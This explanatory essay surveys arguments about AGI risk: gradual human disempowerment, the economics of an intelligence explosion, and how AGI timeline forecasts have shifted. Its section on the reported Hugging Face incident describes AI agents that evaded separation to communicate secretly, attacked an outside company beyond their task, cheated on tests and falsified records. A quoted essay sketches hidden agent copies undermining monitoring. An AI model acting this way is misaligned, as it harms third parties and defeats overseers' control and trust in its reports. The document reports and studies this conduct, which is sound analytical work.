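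In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. A company that replaced its staff with AI would cut its costs, and its competitors would have to copy it or lose business. As wages became a smaller share of the economy, companies would have less reason to make things for people who live on wages.

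Governments would face similar incentives. States funded by oil can more easily ignore their citizens because they depend less on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by taxes on AI companies to behave similarly. Its police and army might also need few humans, and human soldiers have sometimes refused to fire on a crowd. In culture, harmful ideologies have so far needed human believers, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that wrote, chose and passed on ideas could keep such an ideology going.

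Kulveit and colleagues argue that if voters taxed AI and shared out the money, people would come to depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them. In their view, people might stay rich but have little say over the future, or AI-run businesses might bid up the price of land and energy until people could no longer afford to live. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom they quote, sees a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually hand over control after AGI and die out as a result. His estimate is about ten times Carlsmith's original figure, which was for a different route to catastrophe.

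All of this requires AI that can do nearly all human work, but such AI could take decades to arrive. The argument is weaker on ownership, because people could go on owning the AI companies and living on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues point to England's landed aristocracy, which lost power to industrialists despite its great initial wealth. That is a good example of losing influence, but the aristocrats mostly stayed comfortable. A similar loss of influence to AI would be an existential catastrophe only if property rights eventually failed, or if a comfortable humanity with no say over its future had already lost most of what matters.

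### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the AI evaluator METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

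The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and many had been given, by mistake, tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way. They soon worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating. But they believed an automated grader would read the records of their work and disqualify them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, no such check existed, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

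Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. About 7 per cent of the records that the investigators read contained small falsifications, which the agents had made while testing ways to fool the grader. (A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* asked for the name of one agent that had refused to take part, so that people could honour it.)

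This happened without an intelligence explosion. In September, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) judged in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the productivity gains from automating AI research were still too small to start one. The incident is therefore direct evidence that AI developed at the present pace can do harm its makers neither wanted nor expected. It also supports Carlsmith's third premise, since OpenAI had built capable, useful systems that sought access nobody had given them. The problem is not limited to OpenAI's models, since an agent running Anthropic's Claude attacked a real software project in the UK AI Security Institute test that Christiano cites.

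The attack is much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents were trying to pass a test, and one of the main organisers apparently lost interest in the attack once it no longer seemed useful for passing. The damage was far less than Carlsmith's trillion dollars. Most of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside their control shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest. The setting was also unusual, because the test called for hacking and many of the agents could not pass it honestly.

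The investigation's terms excluded the most important questions: how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse. METR had wanted inquiries into such incidents to cover the causes in training and had accepted that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were running the same model, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

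Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels more than halfway to an AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually take over the development of their successors. A commenter suggested a simpler reading, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task. Both readings fit the evidence, and the simpler one isn't very reassuring, because an AI with a harder task might have reason to go further. But Cotra's forecast assumes that capabilities will keep rising extremely fast, so it doesn't show that AI would take over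 if they rose at an ordinary pace.

### Whether slow failures leave time to fix them

Critics can accept that AGI would be dangerous at any speed and still say that an explosion would make it much more dangerous. Gradual progress would let people learn from early failures, for example by passing laws or recalling products, as critics of Yudkowsky and Soares point out. Carlsmith agrees that rapid progress leaves less time to learn from failures, and Chan and colleagues add that it could weaken human oversight and the checks that governments and companies place on one another. As an illustration, if an explosion raised Carlsmith's fourth probability from 65 to 80 per cent and his fifth from 40 to 60, his total would rise from about 5 to about 9.5 per cent.

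People sometimes hold back from a dangerous technology. Carlsmith notes that accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that ethical objections have prevented human cloning. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts such as *Gradual Disempowerment* include plenty of feedback that makes things worse but leave out any that makes them better. He finds it implausible, given how people have reacted to earlier technologies, that society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. Because people act on what they expect, he predicts political movements, conflict and reversals, possibly before the most powerful AI exists. The resistance might not be peaceful, and he thinks it could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

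Carlsmith doubts that warnings would be enough. Developers may fix the behaviour they can see without fixing its cause. Training an AI not to lie, for example, may only teach it to avoid lies that people catch. More capable systems are also better at predicting which misbehaviour people would notice, so the warnings could become rarer while the problem remained. And some companies would carry on despite the warnings. With climate change, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were moving towards agreement in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when Carlsmith wrote.

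In a small example from the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had a warning and time to act on it, but its fix left the cause in place. Its agents had been using forbidden message boards during training since May. In early July the company found that agents had been misusing one of its internal systems, so it paused some of its tests and replaced the system, which erased the messages there. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had found another way to communicate.

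Gradual disempowerment might happen without a clear warning. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence while enjoying cheaper goods, better public services and less crime, and might not object until it was too late to do much about it. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a government with automated police has less to fear from a protest. A country that kept humans in charge could also fall behind one that did not.

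Jedlička is probably right that many people would resist, so much depends on whether they do it while the economy still needs them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) would like more attention paid to such questions. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and few authors who considered politics, infrastructure or the power of large technology companies. They searched for papers in September 2024, before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring things such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. They concede that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

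## Whether AI doing AI research would keep speeding itself up

In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined what would happen if AI took over the job of making computers faster. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, retells the case. The first doubling in speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run on the new computers, think twice as fast, and need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on:

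2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years, computers would have doubled in speed infinitely many times.

Solomonoff's case leaves out nearly everything that makes research hard. It assumes that the hundredth doubling takes no more thought than the first, and that research never has to wait for experiments to finish or chip factories to open. Modern models keep his feedback loop but include some of these difficulties.

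### The equation behind the loop

Chan and colleagues start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

- A is the quality of AI software, for example how little computing power a developer needs to train a system of a given ability. dA/dt is how fast A is rising.
- E is the amount of research labour, counting both people and AI systems.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
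- β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality, which is E^λ ÷ A^β. More research labour raises the growth rate, and past progress lowers it because the remaining ideas are harder to find.

Now suppose AI does all the research. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Putting E = kA into the equation, where k is a constant, gives

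growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, while the harder ideas divide it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the workforce wins and progress speeds up. That is the same as saying that r, which is λ/β, is above 1.

Chan and colleagues use central estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace of software progress.

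| Doublings completed | Length of the latest one | Months since the start | Pace compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 10.6 | 2.3 times |
| 6 | 1.2 months | 15.2 | 5.1 times |
| 9 | 0.5 months | 17.3 | 11.4 times |

The pace passes ten times its starting level after about 17 months, when five weeks would bring as much progress as a year did at the start. The infinite series adds up to 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.763), or about 19 months, so all the remaining doublings would have to happen in less than two months. Some limit would make the equation useless long before then.

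The equation is also unreliable at the start. Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and models use about 500,000 on a research task of up to eight hours. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million with a tenfold margin of error either way. Leading companies now employ thousands of human researchers. With λ at 1.40, the equation implies that a workforce a thousand times larger would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, which nobody expects. Chan and colleagues avoid this result by starting from today's pace, and they warn that economists have tested such equations only against growth of a few per cent a year.

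### How well anyone knows r

The estimates of λ and β come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied the history of three subfields of AI research in 2025. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90 per cent credible intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value with 90 per cent probability, are very wide:

- 0.73 to 2.09
- 0.38 to 2.71
- 1.07 to 3.21

Two of the three intervals include values of r below 1, at which the feedback loop fades. If r were 0.73 and β stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take about 21 per cent longer than the last, and nine doublings would take about eight years instead of 17 months. As an illustration, Li and colleagues turned the first interval into a probability distribution, in which r had a 74 per cent chance of being above 1.

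The estimate of λ looks too high. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to get in each other's way. In the version of the equation that Ord discusses, λ cannot be above 1. One likely explanation is that some of the progress attributed to researchers came from computers, since companies were adding both at once. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look higher than it would be if computing power stopped growing.

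The ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress speeds up, but the difference between them determines how quickly. A lower λ would therefore delay the tenfold pace even with the same r. If λ were 1 and r still 1.39, β would be 0.72, and the tenfold pace would arrive after about 23 months instead of 17.

Other errors could mean that the true r is higher than estimated. Most estimates cover only the first stage of training and leave out later improvements, such as teaching a model to use tools. They also treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of ordinary ones, but perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which could bias the result in either direction.

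### How long one trip round the loop takes

The equation treats research as continuous, with each small improvement immediately helping to produce the next. But developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build its successor. Ord compares this to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Steps that short hardly matter, but each cycle of AI development can take months.

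Ord proves that software quality can reach infinity by a finite date only if two conditions hold. Generations must get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's case, and their gains must add up without limit. Any minimum generation time, such as a week, therefore rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, because only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

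It does not rule out extremely fast growth. If a system scores 2 on some scale of ability and each round adds the square of its current score, the score goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. With three-month rounds, that takes a year. If the score instead grew continuously under the same rule, it would reach infinity in about six weeks.

Ord also uses the letter r, but for the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r, which equals 1 + λ − β in the notation of Chan and colleagues. With their central estimates, this exponent and the ratio λ/β are both about 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1. If λ were 0.7 and β 0.5, the ratio would be 1.4 and Ord's exponent 1.2. As long as β is positive, the two are above 1 in exactly the same cases.

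Li and colleagues get a similar result by adding a fixed delay to the equation. If each improvement takes three months to reach the AI researchers, A never becomes infinite, but in the long run its logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. For example, if A had grown a thousandfold by some date, its total growth would be about a millionfold 6.4 months later and a trillionfold 6.4 months after that.

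The longest delay in the software loop is probably the training run, which can take three months or more. Developers could shorten the loop by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far either method can go.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can shrink to zero. On one path he considers plausible, growth starts at today's human pace, speeds up as AI shortens the research loop, settles at a much faster machine pace, and slows as AI approaches some limit. He points out that even a tenfold speed-up, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year. An intelligence explosion therefore does not depend on a mathematical singularity.

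### Whether thinking can replace computing

AI systems doing research would still need computers to test their ideas. If a company had a million of these systems but no more computers than before, the systems might spend most of their time waiting for results. But they might also choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, extra thinking can largely make up for missing experiments. If it is below 1, progress needs both, and extra researchers soon stop helping. In that case, a software explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider this fairly implausible, because even a fixed team of human researchers could then cause an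 explosion.

They estimated σ from the way OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and computing from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper compared with salaries, so they could look at how strongly the companies shifted towards it. The result depends on what they count:

| What researchers work with | Estimate of σ | Meaning for a software explosion |
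| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw computing power | 2.58 | Possible, if r is above 1 |
| Experiments nearly as large as the leading models | −0.10 | Very unlikely without more computers |

A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. The estimates differ because the leading AI models grew so quickly. Each calculation became cheaper, but the price of an experiment near the size of the latest AI model rose faster than wages.

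The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. They also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate for the same year puts final training runs at only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing, and experiments at 90 per cent. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, σ would not be affected, but if the true ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly distorted. The first estimate is also fragile, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they calculated the price of computing.

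Researchers can already learn a good deal about large models from small experiments, which favours the optimistic estimate. But some improvements only make a big difference at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power but fairly small ones when they use little. If most good ideas are like that, AI researchers could invent much better algorithms and still have to wait for more chips to benefit much from them.

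### Data and the tasks that AI cannot do

Models also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers can already work around this by having a model make many attempts, then training it to reinforce whatever led to the ones that pass a check. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. In biology, checking an attempt may require a slow and expensive experiment.

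*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the acceleration could be narrow. AI might get better at improving algorithms, and at other work that is easy to check, much faster than it gets better at messier work. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that AI research uses. However, a narrow system might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly make them better at everything else.

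Tasks that AI cannot do could also slow the speedup. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple case in which training has two necessary steps, and the total compute is the sum of what each step uses. If each step uses 1 unit and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth of that, the total falls from 2 to 1.01, so training becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress jumps, then stalls until AI can improve the other step as well. Some steps also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

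A theoretical analysis that Chan and colleagues cite found that AI could still set off an intelligence explosion if it took over the remaining tasks in software and hardware research quickly enough. The reasoning is the same as in Thorstad's point about the slow tenth of a process, and it is just as hard to turn into a forecast, because nobody has good data on which tasks will remain.

### How strong the loop is today

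An r above 1 describes what would happen after AI had taken over all AI research. It doesn't show that the loop is already strong enough while people still do part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues examined the present loop, asking whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. They call such continued acceleration self-sustaining.

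They measure AI's ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Their rough calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while the effort going into research also roughly tripled. In the long run, 1 per cent more research effort therefore gives algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient.
2. Raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient.
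3. So the loop sustains itself only if each extra point increases research effort by at least 15 per cent.

For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when nobody had shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, or about 9 per cent more productive per point, compounded. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive.

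Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey found gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers, which would put the loop much further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over a period when AI went from being little help to doing much of the work, so the latest models probably add more than that per point.

The threshold is uncertain too. If research effort still triples each year but algorithms improve tenfold, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list, the threshold falls from 15 per cent to about 7. The loop would then already be strong enough to keep speeding itself up. If research effort is growing faster than they assumed, the threshold rises. They had little information about that growth because companies do not publish how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

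That division also matters because, in their model, the benefit of a more capable AI researcher depends on how much of the research budget goes to running AI researchers. Using older estimates of the value of capability, one extra point would add 15 to 30 per cent to research effort if AI labour took up the whole budget, and proportionally less otherwise. AI labour would therefore have to take up between half and all of the budget to reach the 15 per cent threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months, but did not say how large the share had become.

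In a note for METR, two of the economists behind the calculation describe it as a very loose first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Money could also strengthen the loop, because better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this is already happening inside AI companies. This process is slower than the software loop, but it could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop were too weak to do so alone.

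### Measurements from inside the companies

AI companies have started to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues report these:

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic | Low single digits, January 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Anthropic research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | 1%, March 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
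| Lines of code merged per Anthropic engineer per day | 2024 level | About 8 times as many, spring 2026 |
| How often Claude made better research decisions than human researchers | 50%, models from 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |

The second row is probably the most informative. AI can write most of the code while people still decide what to build, check the results and work out why an experiment failed. Work that AI completes under only loose supervision includes more of these tasks, and its share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in five months. But people still did most of the work, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

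None of these figures measures how fast AI itself is improving. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research as a whole less than it speeds up the tasks it helps people with, because people's work is only part of what research requires.

Anthropic's own figures are also lower for the measure closer to actual progress. It reports eight times as much code, but its engineers feel only four times as productive. The two figures come from different methods and starting points, so the exact ratio means little, but we would expect this pattern if writing code were no longer the slowest part of research. It fits Nathan Lambert's view that friction wastes much of the extra effort.

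A doubling in the pace of a company's progress would not show that the loop was sustaining itself, because AI could double the pace once and leave it there. The doubling could also be an early stage of a much larger acceleration. A single estimate of the pace cannot distinguish these possibilities, but repeated estimates could show whether the pace is still rising and how much each new model adds.

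### How early anyone could tell

Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove whether growth is heading for a singularity. Monthly growth that kept rising by 10 percentage points, from 10 per cent to 20 to 30 and so on, would look explosive, but the total would still be finite on every date. Slow growth now could also become much faster later. Rising returns are evidence for an explosion, but Ord would also look at whether those returns are still rising and how far generation times can fall.

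The choice of measure can also mislead. METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs before it fails. If AI became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work tested, its time horizon would be infinite, but it might still be unable to learn from a few examples or come up with an original idea.

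Li and colleagues asked an easier question: how soon could an observer distinguish accelerating progress from steady exponential growth? In their model, improvements arrive at random times, and under acceleration they arrive more and more often. The observer sees every improvement as it happens, knows how often they came at the start, and knows exactly how strong the acceleration would be if there was any. The observer then has to decide with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. With the central estimates of λ and β and the same initial pace, the answer depends on how large each improvement is:

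| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months until the observer can tell | Average months then left before the model reaches infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| A doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

The observer gets more data early on when progress comes in many small improvements. If it comes in doublings, the observer needs nine of them, and by then AI research is already running more than ten times as fast as at the start. Real observers know much less about the rate of improvement than the observer in the model, and outsiders may see only the AI systems that a company releases. But people inside a company can look at research logs, computing budgets and experiments, which the model leaves out.

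Waiting for proof could also leave too little time to respond. When progress comes in doublings, the date on which the model reaches infinity varies widely by chance alone, with a 90 per cent range of about 10 to 32 months after the start. Li and colleagues calculate that a response that takes a year to prepare has at least a 95 per cent chance of being ready in time only if it begins while software quality is still expected to take at least 5.6 months to double. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the first doubling takes only 4.5 months, so a year-long response that began on the first day would have about a one in seven chance of coming too late.

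## When forecasters expect it and how earlier forecasts have fared

On 10 November 2026, the *AI 2027* group moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that the SAR milestone would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development much, and gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than a year earlier, one member of the group had expected AI to take over programming, an easier milestone, in late 2029, and another had expected it in 2032.

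### How a forecaster arrives at a date

The simplest method is to extend a trend until it reaches some threshold. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group that wrote *AI 2027*, includes an example based on revenue. In late 2025 the leading AI companies were earning about $20 billion a year, and the total was growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. However, nobody knows what level of revenue corresponds to AGI, and earlier fast-growing technology industries all levelled off.

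Forecasters can also model how AI speeds up its own development. In the group's three-stage model, AI first automates coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third stage, AI does all AI research, and progress may accelerate or fade. To get a spread of dates, the forecasters run the model many times, drawing each uncertain quantity from a range they have chosen. Some of the ranges come from data and the rest are guesses.

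Forecasters then adjust the model's result using their own judgement, which can change the forecast a lot. In December 2025, Eli Lifland's version of the model gave a median of late 2030 for the automation of coding. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain undiscovered mistakes.

The same forecast can look early or late depending on which figure someone quotes. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 12 per cent in 2029 and 10 per cent in 2030, and spreads the rest over later decades. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2030. AGI forecasts usually have this lopsided shape because AGI can't arrive in the past but could take a very long time. Someone who compares one forecaster's mode with another's median may therefore see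 a gap of several years even if the two forecasts are identical.

Milestones cause the same trouble. Besides SAR, the group forecasts two others:

- Automated Coder (AC): an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists other things people mean: the time until AI changes the physical world, until human decisions can no longer affect the outcome, and until everyone is dead. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, and he gave SAR, the harder milestone, an even chance of arriving before 2029. Three months later he expected SAR in 2027.

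### Five forecasts in nineteen months

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 | First forecast |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | 2032 | A new model, in which AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster progress on long coding tasks |
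| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on productivity and revenue |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | Evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research |

The first four rows give medians. A superhuman coder is a somewhat more demanding milestone than AC, so the first two rows are not exactly comparable.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on *AI 2027*, and other members had medians as late as the early 2030s. The post suggests treating the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about four-fifths of the possibilities are slower.

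In mid-2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal went through the code of the group's first model and concluded that the model's structure was badly flawed. One part of the model extrapolated METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. One forecaster on the team set that threshold at 1.5 months and another at 10 years. The model started every run at a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's measurements were much less precise. The most serious objection was that the forecasters put about 40 per cent of their probability on horizons growing faster than exponentially, with little evidence for it in the data.

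Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. If a 15-minute horizon doubles every six months, it reaches 256 hours after five years, or about a month and a half of full-time work. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after the same five years. The two curves look much alike at first. Several curves drawn by titotal fitted the historical data about equally well but gave completely different forecasts.

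Lifland accepted some of these criticisms and revised the model. A much more extensive rebuild in December 2025 moved the median forecast for a superhuman coder about five years later. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller estimated effect from early automation. In the first model, software improvements never got harder to find, and a bug exaggerated how much AI would help along the way. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about one year, accounting for the computers needed to run experiments added another, and changes to other estimates added about one more.

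The forecasters' own medians moved less than the model's. Lifland had never believed the first model's date of December 2028 and had said 2030. Kokotajlo wrote that he still intuitively expected earlier dates than the new model gave, but that his intuition was probably wrong. Over the next year, he moved his forecast back towards those earlier dates.

By April 2026, measurements had led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of how long METR's time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his from 5.5 to 4.5 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo also changed his judgement of what the measurements mean, lowering the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

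In their August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) relied less on time horizons and preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated uplift at 2, thought the part above 1 doubled every 5 months, and set the threshold for AC at 20. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest, gives November 2027. If uplift in August was only 1.2, the top of the range in an earlier METR study, a 5-month doubling time gives May 2029.

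Kokotajlo found it encouraging that time horizons, uplift and revenue all led to similar dates. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the uncertain inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen inputs that favoured their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. The ranges were also very wide. Lifland gave AC a 10 per cent chance of arriving by June 2027 and the same chance of arriving after October 2070.

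### The November forecast

The biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of so large a speedup by November.

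They then estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | Date of SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Keep only the model runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each gain in capability on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
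| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods depend on information about one company, so they could all be wrong together. The February date has a further problem. If an observation is very unlikely under a model, the few runs that match it are unusual, and the mismatch may mean that the model is wrong in a way that affects those runs too. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speedup in May, the predicted dates became later.

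Economist-style objections came quickly. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely endorsed METR's findings but then concluded that people were reading too much into them. He points out that METR studied AI research, while TED-AI has to beat experts at nearly everything. The findings therefore give no new evidence about whether a lack of data will hold AI back in other fields. The group's estimated chance of TED-AI before 2028 depends on the step from SAR to TED-AI taking only months.

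Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the speedup. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computers for experiments as they became more productive. In one model he cites, doubling the growth of computing for experiments makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If the 1.7-fold figure includes an effect of that size, AI's contribution would be closer to 1.4-fold.

He also thinks the productivity figures are too high. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported working up to 12 times as fast with the latest AI. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of its researchers to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers what share of the staff they would give up to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The typical answer was 40 per cent, which implies a speedup of about 1.3, but this excludes any speedup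 GPT-5.2 had already provided. The true figure is probably higher than 1.3 and well below 12.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with records of AI's performance inside companies. Extending METR's data to September 2026 gives a horizon of 26.7 hours, the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. On real work, the figure is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 at Google. Real tasks are messier than test problems, and some may have been impossible for anyone. Still, the gap is a strong reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as a description of office work. It does less to weaken the November forecast, which relied mainly on other measures, and Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic.

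Mowshowitz takes a position between the group and its critics. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. He also thinks people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since the companies had been describing the same acceleration.

### How the group graded itself

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their AI 2027 scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They divided each measure's actual pace by its predicted pace, combined the results, and found that progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted. With more data they raised this to about 75 per cent in July, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

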